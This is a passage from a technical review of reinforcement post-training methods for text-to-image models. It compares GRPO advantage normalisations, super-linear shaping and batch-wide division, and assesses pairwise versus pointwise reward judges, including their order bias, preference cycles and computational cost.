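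*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP scores to illustrate the problem. One group of images scores 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, although the gaps in the first group are ten times as large and more likely to reflect real differences.

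The table shows the advantage of the best image in each group under several rules. In the batch-wide row, these eight images are the whole batch.

| Rule | Best image, wide gaps | Best image, narrow gaps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean only | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 10 |
| Divide by the batch's standard deviation | 1.71 | 0.17 | 10 |
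| Square the distance from the mean | 0.000225 | 0.00000225 | 100 |
| Win rates, normalised within the group | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1 |

Win rates give the two groups equal weight, as ordinary GRPO does. Dropping the divisor would not change that, because the win rates run from 0 to 1 in both groups. Pref-GRPO and the repairs address the same problem, but the repairs make near-ties count for less, while Pref-GRPO keeps them at full weight and relies on the judge to order them correctly.

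### Dropping the group's standard deviation

The simplest repair subtracts the mean and stops there:

$$A_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

Sun and colleagues justify it with a proposition that the normalised advantage is a biased estimate of the true one. They sort possible rewards into $n$ intervals. Interval $j$ has probability $p_j$ and an expected standard deviation $\sigma_j$ within the group, and $r_j-\eta_j$ is the distance between the image's reward and the average reward there. The true advantage is $\sum_j p_j(r_j-\eta_j)$, but GRPO's expected advantage is

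$$\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma_j+\epsilon}\,p_j\,(r_j-\eta_j),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator.

The factor $(G-1)/G$ appears because the mean includes each image's own score. It is harmless because it is the same for every prompt. Sun and colleagues blame the factor $1/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)$, which they say can make the advantage much too large.

Whether it overestimates anything depends on the units, because rescaling a reward model's scores changes $\sigma_j$ but not the advantages. The only part of the proposition that still holds is that $\sigma_j$ varies between prompts, and this variation is the distortion in the two groups of CLIP scores.

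Research on text gives a clearer account of when this matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each reward as the true quality $f_i$ plus random noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly

$$\sigma_r^2\approx\text{Var}(f)+\tau^2.$$

Normalisation gives each prompt's rewards the same total variance, however much of it comes from noise rather than quality. This helps when rewards are reliable, but amplifies noise when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

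Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 0.003 in two groups, while quality has a standard deviation of 0.010 in one and 0.001 in the other. Noise makes up 8% of the variance in the first group and 90% in the second. It accounts for 15% of the variance in the two groups' combined advantages when the gaps are raw, and 49% when they are normalised.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model. They trained it on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt scored by a separate reward model, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. Removing the standard deviation from ordinary GRPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from a second benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, each with an error margin of roughly three to four points.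 The responses also became slightly more varied.

The benefit was less uniform when they added a reward for diversity. Removing the divisor raised the AlpacaEval result from 51.6% to 55.2% but lowered the creative-writing result from 69.7% to 68.8%. On mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the divisor made little difference. This agrees with their account, since a correct answer's reward contains no noise.

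The ablation changes only the normalisation and measures quality with a different model from the one that supplied the reward, so it is good evidence that the divisor can do harm. But it concerns text, and image rewards may have different errors. The explanation also assumes random noise rather than the consistent bias that seems to drive reward hacking.

### Super-linear advantage shaping

Sun and colleagues did not settle for subtracting the mean. They derived the best small change to the generator under a KL constraint and found that it is proportional to the advantage. An image a tenth as far above the mean gets a tenth of the push. They consider this too weak a way of separating real improvements from noise, so they made the relation steeper:

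$$\tilde A_i=\text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma},\qquad \Delta r_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

With $\gamma=0$, the formula gives the raw gap between an image's score and the mean. With $\gamma=1$, an image whose score is twice as far from the mean gets four times the weight in the update. The formula comes from loosening the KL constraint for images with large advantages and tightening it for those with small ones.

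Without a divisor, the size of the update would depend on the units of the reward. Sun and colleagues therefore also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. They call the complete method Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS).

SLAS relies on large score gaps being trustworthy. In the example with eight images, one scoring 0.299 and the others between 0.280 and 0.286, $\gamma=1$ would give the top image 78% of the total weight, counting pushes in both directions. Its share would be 47% with raw gaps and 22% with win rates. If the reward model overrated that image, SLAS would make the error worse. Large errors occur. In Hong and colleagues' test, HPSv2 scored a defective picture of a handbag 0.063 above a clean one.

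Sun and colleagues compared SLAS with DanceGRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev. Both methods trained on the same public prompts, with a reward that combined CLIP and HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the GenEval score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 with DanceGRPO and to 0.53 with SLAS. The difference between the methods was much larger on FLUX.1-dev. The last three columns below show scores for individual abilities from the short-prompt version of UniGenBench++.

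| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | UniGenBench++, short prompts | UniGenBench++, long prompts | Style | Text rendering | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.66 | 61.08 | 69.22 | 86.20 | 37.64 | 27.52 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.54 | 60.64 | 65.72 | 76.30 | 28.16 | 37.61 |
| SLAS | 0.67 | 62.60 | 68.32 | 82.30 | 28.16 | 41.06 |

DanceGRPO made the generator worse at following prompts on GenEval, and SLAS avoided most of that damage. SLAS also reached higher HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores than DanceGRPO during training, so weaker optimisation of the reward cannot alone explain its better images. DanceGRPO's sample images had exaggerated contrast and heavy stylisation, and SLAS reduced both.

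Style and text rendering were still worse than before training, and SLAS did worse than DanceGRPO on world knowledge and grammar for short prompts. On long prompts, its overall score remained below the untrained generator's, which Sun and colleagues attribute to training mostly on short prompts.

The experiment also changed the divisor and the exponent together. Sun and colleagues did not train a generator with the mean alone, or with batch-wide division and ordinary gaps, so we cannot tell whether the steeper formula helped. They do not report the value of $\gamma$ either. The language-model ablation is better evidence about removing the divisor, while the SLAS experiment better supports the claim that changing the normalisation can reduce hacking in images.

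### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

Batch-wide division on its own is a smaller change. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, write the advantage as

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(\text{group})}{\text{std}(\text{batch})+10^{-4}}.$$

Every image is still compared with others for the same prompt, but all groups in the batch share one divisor. A group whose scores are close together therefore keeps its small influence.

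The batch's standard deviation includes differences between prompts as well as within groups. Suppose the average HPSv2 score varies between prompts by a standard deviation of 0.03, while images for one prompt vary by 0.005. The divisor is then about 0.03, and a typical advantage is 0.16 rather than 1. The arbitrary offsets that Bradley–Terry training leaves between prompts therefore still enlarge the divisor. They cannot favour one image over another, because the whole batch shares one divisor, but they weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as a sixfold increase in $\beta$ would.

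Dividing by a batch-wide value also lets the advantages shrink as a generator's images for each prompt become more alike, because the divisor still includes the differences between prompts.

According to Lee and colleagues, Flow-GRPO's implementation already divides by the batch-wide standard deviation. This matters for the small-differences explanation because Wang and colleagues trained their score-maximising baselines with Flow-GRPO. If those runs shared one divisor across the batch, the images became over-saturated and dark without group-level division, the cause proposed in the illusory-advantage argument.

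The published accounts do not settle which divisor the Pref-GRPO baselines used. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the advantage that divides by the group's own standard deviation, and Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) do the same when describing Flow-GRPO in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*. Lee and colleagues make a claim about the code, which can differ from a published formula and change between versions, but their introduction also says that "per-group scaling" amplifies small differences. Only the code and settings behind the baselines would settle this, and until someone checks them, those runs are weak evidence that group-level division causes reward hacking.

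*CANDOR* also contains a useful test of whether batch-wide division prevents hacking. Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards that the generator computes for itself. One is self-confidence, which measures how accurately the generator can remove noise added to its own finished image. The other, named CANDOR like the paper, measures how much the prompt helps it do so:

$$D=\log\text{MSE}(\varnothing)-\log\text{MSE}(c).$$

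Here $\text{MSE}(c)$ is the generator's denoising error with the prompt, and $\text{MSE}(\varnothing)$ is its error without it. A plain background is easy to denoise either way, so it raises self-confidence but should have little effect on $D$.

Before training, Lee and colleagues compared pairs of images for the same GenEval prompt in which one image was more correct. Self-confidence ranked the better image higher in 48% of pairs, about as often as guessing would. Its correlation with image complexity, measured by compressed file size, was −0.75. CANDOR ranked the better image higher in 60% of pairs and had almost no correlation with complexity.

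They then trained on each reward with the same recipe. Training on self-confidence lowered the GenEval score from 0.687 to 0.474 and the text-rendering score from 0.626 to 0.446. The average compressed size of the GenEval images fell from 334 to 213 kibibytes, which is consistent with a drift towards simpler pictures. Training on CANDOR instead raised the GenEval score to 0.706 and the text-rendering score to 0.704.

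According to the paper's formula, both runs used batch-wide division, and both had a KL penalty. Neither measure stopped the generator from exploiting a reward with a strong bias towards simplicity, but changing the reward did. Batch-wide division may still help, since no run used the group's own standard deviation for comparison, but the result shows that it cannot make a badly biased reward safe.

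### Adding absolute quality to the advantage

Shao and colleagues object to relative rewards more generally. GRPO can give identical advantages to a group of four poor images and a group of four excellent ones, which they argue traps training in local improvements. They also repeat the complaint about tiny standard deviations, and add that the signal disappears when all images in a group receive the same reward.

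Their remedy is called Adaptive Dual Advantage Estimation. It works with estimated values for each denoising step rather than only a score for the finished image. After each step, the method jumps directly to a rough version of the final picture and scores it. The value $Q_i$ adds up the scores from that step onwards, with a discount for later ones. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\omega_i\,\frac{(1+\alpha)Q_i-\text{mean}(Q)}{\text{std}(Q)},\qquad \alpha=k\,\text{std}(Q),$$

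where $k$ is a constant chosen for each task and $\omega_i$ gives more weight to steps with high values. Substituting $\alpha$ makes the formula easier to read:

$$\hat A_i=\omega_i\left[\frac{Q_i-\text{mean}(Q)}{\text{std}(Q)}+k\,Q_i\right].$$

The method keeps the normalised advantage, including the division by the group's standard deviation, and adds a multiple of each image's own value. With $k=1$ and $\omega_i=1$, the best image gets an advantage of 1.74 in a group with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 2.24 in a group with values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

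The added term makes less use of absolute quality than this example suggests. Adding the same number to every advantage in a group leaves the expected update unchanged, if we ignore clipping and the step weights. On average, $kQ_i$ therefore has nearly the same effect as $k(Q_i-\text{mean}(Q))$, the raw gap multiplied by $k$. If every image has the same value, the added term pushes all of them up equally, which on average moves the generator in no particular direction.

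The method in effect mixes normalised gaps with raw ones. Groups with wide gaps gain influence, as they do when developers drop the divisor, but groups with narrow gaps keep the full-size normalised term. This partly fixes the small-differences problem, though Shao and colleagues present the method as a way of using absolute quality.

Their objection applies at least as strongly to Pref-GRPO. Eight terrible images and eight superb ones receive the same set of advantages if the judge ranks each group consistently. Adding $k$ times the win rate would not help, because a win rate does not measure how good the whole group is. To measure that, the judge would need to compare the images with something outside the group, such as a fixed set of reference images.

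However, I don't think this is a serious defect of win rates, because only differences within a group determine the expected direction of the update for that prompt. Absolute quality could still help developers decide which prompts need more training, provided scores are comparable across prompts. That is true of a program that measures the share of letters rendered correctly, but not of PickScore and HPSv2, which learned from comparisons within prompts.

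Shao and colleagues tested their advantage formula separately from the rest of their method, on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without a KL penalty. DeQA again measured image quality.

| Training | Text accuracy | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 5.39 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 5.13 |
| Flow-GRPO with the dual advantage | 0.94 | 3.88 | 0.86 | 22.27 | 5.21 |

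The new advantage recovered about half of the drop in DeQA and nearly all of the drop in ImageReward, with slightly better text accuracy. The pointwise reward was the same, so changing how training uses scores can reduce the damage. The reason is less clear. Raw gaps may have reduced the influence of groups in which all the images were nearly perfect, but the added term also shifts every advantage upwards, which may affect training when clipping applies.

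A KL penalty helped at least as much. Ordinary Flow-GRPO with the penalty reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and a DeQA score of 4.06, almost the same image quality as before training. In a separate experiment on GenEval, the complete method of Shao and colleagues raised DeQA to 3.45 without a penalty, but ordinary Flow-GRPO with one reached 4.01. Changing the advantage seems useful mainly when the penalty is absent or weak.

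### Does a repair only slow the drift?

Wang and colleagues objected that shrinking the advantages only slows the drift. They are right if developers shrink every advantage by the same factor, which is much like lowering the learning rate.

The repairs shrink some groups more than others, which changes the direction of the combined update. In the earlier example with two groups of images, using raw gaps cuts the push towards saturation from 69% to 19% of the push towards quality. The generator could still exploit the bias in a long enough run, but it would gain much more quality for each unit of saturation.

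The experiments fit this explanation better than the idea that training merely slowed down. SLAS reached higher training scores than DanceGRPO with less damage to the images, and the dual advantage improved image quality at nearly the same text accuracy. If the generator had only been learning the same things more slowly, its reward should have been lower. Wang and colleagues are still right that changing the normalisation cannot remove a bias from the reward model, as the self-confidence run illustrates. The same limit applies to win rates.

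A direct comparison would train three generators with the same reward model, one on scores normalised with the group's divisor, one on scores normalised with a batch-wide divisor, and one on win rates computed from those same scores. Sun et al. and Shao et al. both cite Pref-GRPO, but Sun et al. compared their method with DanceGRPO and Shao et al. compared theirs with Flow-GRPO, so neither tested scores with changed normalisation against win rates.

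*Pref-GRPO* comes closest to comparing win rates with scores normalised by a batch-wide divisor, because its control used UnifiedReward for both the scores and the win rates. Training on win rates gained 0.70 points on UniGenBench over the score-maximising run. If that run divided by each group's standard deviation, switching to a batch-wide divisor might have achieved as much. If it already used the batch-wide divisor that Lee and colleagues describe, the 0.70 points are the benefit of win rates over scores normalised that way.

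## How reliable are models that compare two images?

Pref-GRPO relies on its judge to rank near-identical images correctly, and Wang and colleagues assume that a model does this better when it is given both images together. Later experiments support this assumption in some settings but not others.

### Two judges on one backbone

The most favourable result comes from driving simulation. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits recorded traffic scenes, for example by making a car spin on the spot or roll over, and renders the result as video. No real footage of the edited scenes exists, so the researchers could not train the video generator to copy it. They used reinforcement learning instead, which required a model to assess the vehicles in the videos.

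They trained a pairwise judge and, for comparison, a pointwise reward model. Both use the same frozen image network, which turns a cropped picture of a vehicle into a vector $z$. The pointwise model maps one vector to a score between 0 and 1. The judge passes both vectors through a small network $h$, in both orders:

$$P(x_1\succ x_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h(z_1,z_2)-h(z_2,z_1)}{2}\right).$$

Swapping the images only reverses the sign inside the sigmoid, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the order of the images cannot change which one is preferred.

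The judge got 95% of the test pairs right and the pointwise model 91%, so the judge made a little over half as many errors. Both use the same backbone, which makes this a much cleaner test of joint comparison than anything in *Pref-GRPO*. The gain makes sense because the judge can do everything the pointwise model can, and it can also weigh a fault differently depending on the other image. Setting $h(z_1,z_2)=2r(z_1)$ turns the judge into an ordinary pointwise model with score $r$.

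A weak baseline may explain part of the gap, however, and an unbounded score would have made the comparison fairer. The pointwise scores lie between 0 and 1, and their difference goes into the sigmoid unscaled. The model can therefore never predict a preference above 73%, and its loss on a pair can't fall below 0.31 even if it ranks every pair correctly. It can still learn the right order, but training keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1, where there is little room for fine distinctions.

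The labels didn't come from people either. The video generator normally receives a rough rendering of the scene for every frame. Zhang and colleagues made worse videos by supplying it only for every second or fourth frame, and labelled vehicles from the better-guided video as better. They also blurred some of the better crops and sharpened some of the worse ones, to stop the judge from relying on sharpness alone. The 95% therefore measures how well the judge recognises faults that were introduced deliberately.

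To train the generator, they produced 16 videos per scene and compared the same vehicle in the same frame across all of them. An image wins a comparison only if the judge gives it a probability above 0.85, so neither image wins a close comparison. This avoids a weakness of Pref-GRPO, whose judge has to pick a winner even between equally good images. A video's reward is its average win rate over all vehicles and frames, with larger vehicles counting more.

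They then trained a second generator on the pointwise scores for 200 steps on five kinds of edit, keeping the other settings unchanged. In the sample images, the pointwise reward improved the vehicles only a little and sometimes introduced artefacts, while the pairwise reward gave better shapes, textures and lighting. The comparison includes no measurements or human ratings. It also changes both the judge and the form of the reward, since one generator learned from win rates and the other from raw scores. A run on win rates computed from the pointwise scores, like the control in *Pref-GRPO*, would have separated the effects of these two changes.

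Win rates within a group cannot show progress, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the trained generator with its starting version. Every five steps, they used the judge to compare a video from each, made for the same scene with the same random seed. The trained generator's score began at 0.5 and rose steadily. But the same judge had also supplied the reward, so the score would have risen even if the generator had learned to exploit the judge.

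### The same model, scoring and comparing

In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, on two benchmarks of human preferences between general text-to-image pairs, GenAI-T2I and MMRB2-T2I. In one set of results, the model apparently compared the two images directly, and it got 66.1% of GenAI-T2I pairs and 64.5% of MMRB2-T2I pairs right. When it scored each image separately, it gave both images the same score in 40.9% and 56.6% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right, its accuracy was 54.6% and 53.5%. Seeing both images therefore seems to raise accuracy by about 11 percentage points for a model with no special training in scoring.

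Training closed most of that gap. Bai and colleagues turned Qwen3.5-9B into a pointwise reward model called TRM (Thinking Reward Model), which writes a checklist for the prompt, checks the image against each item, then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edited ones, annotated by AI models and human experts, and then on about 4,000 preference pairs. With ties again counted as half right, TRM reached 68.4% and 63.9%, roughly what the untrained model scored when it compared images directly. They did not give a pairwise version the same training, which might have put it ahead again.

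On posters, scoring did better than comparing. In *PosterReward*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from Qwen3-VL-8B, another open vision-language model, and tested them on pairs for which at least three of four professional annotators agreed. Their Basic set has images of widely varying quality from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while their Advanced set has images from newer generators that are closer in quality.

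| Model | Input | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | One image | 60.0 | 52.7 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Two images | 68.3 | 50.6 |
| PosterReward-Lite | One image | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| PosterReward | One image | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| PosterReward-Pairwise | Two images | 83.0 | 83.8 |

PosterReward writes an analysis of an image before scoring it, while PosterReward-Lite scores it directly. Both beat PosterReward-Pairwise, which compares two images. The models' training stages and data differed, so the result doesn't show that scoring is the better method. But it is evidence against the idea that comparing is always more accurate, particularly for images of similar quality.

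The two UnifiedReward models matter more for *Pref-GRPO*, because it used UnifiedReward-Think as its judge and UnifiedReward to score images for its strongest baseline. The comparing model was 8.3 points better than the scoring model on the Basic set and slightly worse on the Advanced set, where both were close to guessing. If joint comparison were especially good at detecting small differences, we would expect the opposite. However, posters are unusual because they depend so much on lettering and layout, and neither model was built for them. HPSv3 got only 41.2% on the Advanced set.

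### Swapping the two images

A pairwise judge may change its answer when the two images are shown in the opposite order. Bai and colleagues measured this by showing the model each pair in both orders and checking whether it chose the same image each time. If it did not, it had picked the same position both times, so its verdict gave no information about which image was better.

The table shows their results. The last column follows from the others, because an inconsistent pair always contributes exactly 50% to the average accuracy.

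| Model | Average accuracy | Inconsistent pairs | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% | 71% |

Qwen3.5-9B was inconsistent on slightly more than half the pairs, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin for every verdict. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both image orders (51.3% and 51.5%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. On the pairs where Qwen3-VL-8B was consistent, it was as accurate as the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but it gave no usable verdict on the other 44%.

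These pairs seem to be image edits rather than pictures generated from a prompt, since the average accuracies match those in the paper's image-editing results. Qwen3.5-9B was considerably more accurate on text-to-image pairs, so it may also be more consistent there. The test excludes TRM because it takes one image at a time, so there is no order to swap.

Lai and colleagues found order effects in text-to-image judging too, including in the judge that *Pref-GRPO* used. They measured accuracy separately for pairs where the better image came first and pairs where it came second.

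| Judge | Basic, better image first | Basic, better image second | Advanced, better image first | Advanced, better image second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-Think | 75.1 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 89.9 | 39.2 | 98.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 75.9 |
| PosterReward-Pairwise | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |

On the Advanced set, Qwen3-VL-Plus chose the first image about 92% of the time. UnifiedReward-Think was far less extreme, but its 13.6-point gap on the Basic set means its choice changed with the order of the images for at least 13.6% of those pairs.

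Models that reason in writing can still favour an image because of its position. When Lai and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the best of several similar posters, it tended to pick the first one if that was good enough, and its reasoning mostly justified the choice. Balancing the image order in training data seems to help more. Lai and colleagues randomly swapped the two images in the training pairs for PosterReward-Pairwise, and the model's accuracy differed by at most two points between the two positions.

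In Pref-GRPO, an order effect can produce a clear ranking even when the judge ignores image quality. Suppose the judge always picks the first image in a pair, and the program presents each pair in the order the images were generated. In a group of eight, the first image generated wins all seven of its comparisons, the second wins six, and so on down to zero. The advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53, as they would with a perfect judge.

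An image's place in the list is unrelated to its content, so these false advantages should cancel out over many groups. An order effect therefore mostly wastes training, though it could waste a lot, whereas a bias towards dark images would push the image generator towards making darker images. Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of their judge's verdicts at random, which is equivalent to picking the winner at random in 20% of pairs. A judge as inconsistent as Qwen3.5-9B would in effect pick at random in 54.7% of pairs, well outside the range they tested.

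Judging each pair in both orders, and giving each image half a win if the verdicts disagree, would remove the effect of image order. The number of requests Wang and colleagues report implies that their judge saw each pair only once, so this effect was not averaged out within each pair.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Pairwise verdicts can be circular, whereas scores always put images in order, apart from ties. Suppose a judge compares a group of three images and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each image wins one of its two comparisons, so all three have a win rate of 0.5. This equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal, even though the judge gave three clear verdicts.

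A judge can produce such a cycle without making any mistake. Suppose it picks whichever image is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | A | B | C |
| Anatomy | B | C | A |
| Lighting | C | A | B |

Image A beats image B on lettering and lighting, B beats image C on lettering and anatomy, and C beats A on anatomy and lighting. No image is best overall, so equal win rates are reasonable.

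Errors can also cause cycles. If A is the best of three images and C the worst, a single wrong verdict between those two creates a cycle and removes the whole group's signal. If all three verdicts are coin tosses, a cycle appears one time in four.

In larger groups, a cycle rarely removes all of the training signal. If a fourth image D loses to A, B and C, then those three each have a win rate of 0.67 and D has 0. The advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three and −1.73 for D, so the generator still learns to avoid D.

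The antisymmetric formula in *ReinDriveGen* guarantees only that the two orders of one pair agree, and three such pairs can still form a cycle.

### Win rates as a tournament

An image's win rate depends on the other images in its group, which breaks an assumption behind GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean reward is normally harmless because the other images' rewards don't depend on the image being scored. With win rates, a good image lowers the rewards of all the others in its group.

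Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what GRPO optimises in such cases. They analysed the version that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. For an image $x$ in a group of $G$, let $\text{own}(x)$ be the reward it can expect for itself, and $\text{ext}(x)$ the total reward that the other $G-1$ images can expect when $x$ is among them. To raise the group's average reward, training should favour images according to

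$$\text{own}(x)+\text{ext}(x).$$

They prove that GRPO instead favours images according to

$$\text{own}(x)-\frac{\text{ext}(x)}{G-1}.$$

For ordinary scores, $\text{ext}(x)$ is the same for every $x$, so the two rules agree. When it varies, GRPO gives an image credit for lowering the other images' rewards, which is why the title uses the word "tournament".

GRPO can cancel out rewards for variety because it subtracts the group's mean reward. If both members of a group of two receive a bonus for being different, the bonus raises their rewards equally, and the subtraction removes it. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to survey questions, using two samples per question. Training with GRPO pushed the model towards the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, lowered the error to 0.08.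 They did not test it on image generators.

Win rates are a special case, because every win for one image is a loss for another. If every pair has a winner, the win rates in a group always add up to $G/2$, so $\text{ext}(x)=G/2-\text{own}(x)$. Substituting this into the rule for GRPO gives

$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\text{own}(x)-\frac{G}{2(G-1)}.$$

The second term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the expected update. This leaves the image's own expected win rate (the chance that it beats a random image from the current generator), multiplied by 8/7 in a group of eight. Gao and colleagues therefore call the effect on Pref-GRPO harmless when the win rate is the only reward.

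Team-GRPO would be a mistake here because it credits each image with the change it makes to the group's average reward. That average is always one half, so every advantage would be zero. Pref-GRPO works because GRPO compares the images in a group with each other.

The analysis does matter to developers who combine win rates with other rewards. In groups of eight, GRPO gives the win rate about 14% more weight than intended relative to an ordinary score such as CLIP, but this is easy to correct. A bonus for pairs of images that look different would keep only 3/7 of its intended weight. Developers who added such a bonus to Pref-GRPO to stop the images from becoming too alike would have to more than double its weight.

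Gao and colleagues also show that winner-and-loser rewards like these can leave GRPO's update following no fixed objective. This could matter if preferences form a cycle. For example, a generator might produce three styles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and two images in the same style are equally likely to win. If half its images are in style A and a quarter in each of the others, the expected win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.625 for C. Training then pushes towards C, because it beats the most common style. Once C is common, B has the advantage, and after that A. The generator could keep changing style without getting better. Nobody seems to have observed this in image training, and a judge with a stable favourite would not cause it.

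### The cost of comparing every pair

In a group of $G$ images, each image meets $G-1$ others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, once from each side, so the number of comparisons is

$$\frac{G(G-1)}{2}.$$

| Group size | Scores | Comparisons | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Wang and colleagues report that a step with groups of 8 took 3 seconds with pointwise scores and 7 seconds with pairwise comparisons. With groups of 16, the times were 5 and 22 seconds. Doubling the group size multiplied the number of comparisons by 4.3 but the pairwise time by only about 3.1, perhaps because the judge can process many requests in parallel.

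Comparing each image with only a few others would take less computation, but Bai and colleagues point out that an image's reward would then depend on which others were chosen. An average image might be compared with three strong ones and lose every time.

The judge's design can also reduce the amount of computation. In *ReinDriveGen*, the large image network processes each picture separately, and only the small network $h$ compares pairs. Comparing all pairs of 16 crops therefore takes 16 passes through the large network and 120 light comparisons by $h$. UnifiedReward-Think can't save computation this way, because it processes both images together and generates written reasoning for each pair.

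### Why some developers still train on scores

Lai and colleagues trained their image generators on pointwise scores, even though the order of the images had almost no effect on their pairwise judge's verdicts. They considered pairwise judges well suited to filtering preference data, but thought they required too much computation for reinforcement learning with many samples. Bai and colleagues give the same reason for using pointwise scores, and add that a pairwise judge's inconsistent verdicts could give the generator contradictory feedback about the same pair. They also wanted a large group of images for each prompt, so that the generator had more chances to find a good one, and used 24 per prompt for all three of their text-to-image generators.

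Both teams did use comparisons to train their reward models, where the comparisons have to be made only once. Lai and colleagues built their dataset of 70,000 poster pairs by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GLM-4.5V judge each candidate pair in both orders. They kept a pair if at least five of the six verdicts agreed, and then fitted PosterReward's scores with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The judges could agree and still be wrong. Four human experts checked a sample of 1,000 pairs. Among pairs with six matching verdicts, at least three experts agreed with the judges in 87.2% of cases and disagreed in 4.6%. For the whole dataset, the figures were 78.6% and 10.7%. A wrong label could remain only if all three models chose the wrong image at least once, so the models largely share the remaining errors.

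Bai and colleagues used pairs of images to refine TRM's scores. TRM evaluated each image separately, eight times. They rewarded an evaluation of the preferred image if its score exceeded the rejected image's average by a set margin, and an evaluation of the rejected image if its score fell far enough below the preferred image's average. They had first tried a reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula, but it kept increasing as the gap widened, which drove the scores towards the two ends of the scale. The margin-based reward stops increasing once the scores are far enough apart, much as IPO sets a finite target for the gap.

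Bai and colleagues then trained FLUX.1-dev on TRM's scores alone, without a KL penalty. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, about the same gain as with Pref-GRPO. The prompts, group sizes and other settings differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, TRM is a pointwise model that reasons before scoring, so the similar gain makes it more plausible that Pref-GRPO benefited from a more capable judge rather than from comparing two images. TRM's effect on image quality is harder to assess, because all the text-to-image benchmarks in the study measure how well images follow the prompt.

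## Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and Arena: large systems that still maximise scores

Alibaba's Qwen team relied mainly on DPO, which fits pairwise preferences, for the first Qwen-Image model in 2025. By June 2026, it was training the successor to maximise reward scores instead. Arena Intelligence, which runs a public leaderboard where people vote on image generators, published its own system in October 2026 that also maximises reward scores.

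### DPO first, then GRPO

For the 2025 model, described in *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the generator made several images per prompt from different random seeds, and annotators picked the best and the worst. Some prompts came with a reference picture. If the generated images fell well short of it, the annotators marked only the worst one, and the team paired that image with the reference. The team then trained the generator on all these pairs with DPO, using errors in the predicted velocity where Diffusion-DPO uses errors in the predicted noise. After that, it ran a round of GRPO on a reward model's scores.

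The team chose this order to save computation, not to avoid reward hacking. DPO on a fixed dataset needed little enough computation to run at a relatively large scale, so they kept GRPO for small refinements. Some of the DPO stage was also closer to imitation than to learning from comparisons, because a reference picture was better than anything the generator had made for that prompt.

Other large developers still use DPO. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator trained with DPO on human-annotated pairs. The loss has extra terms for the generator's own errors on the preferred and rejected images. Penalising errors on the preferred image guards against the generator getting worse at denoising both images while the DPO loss falls.

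### Ratings or choices for the reward model

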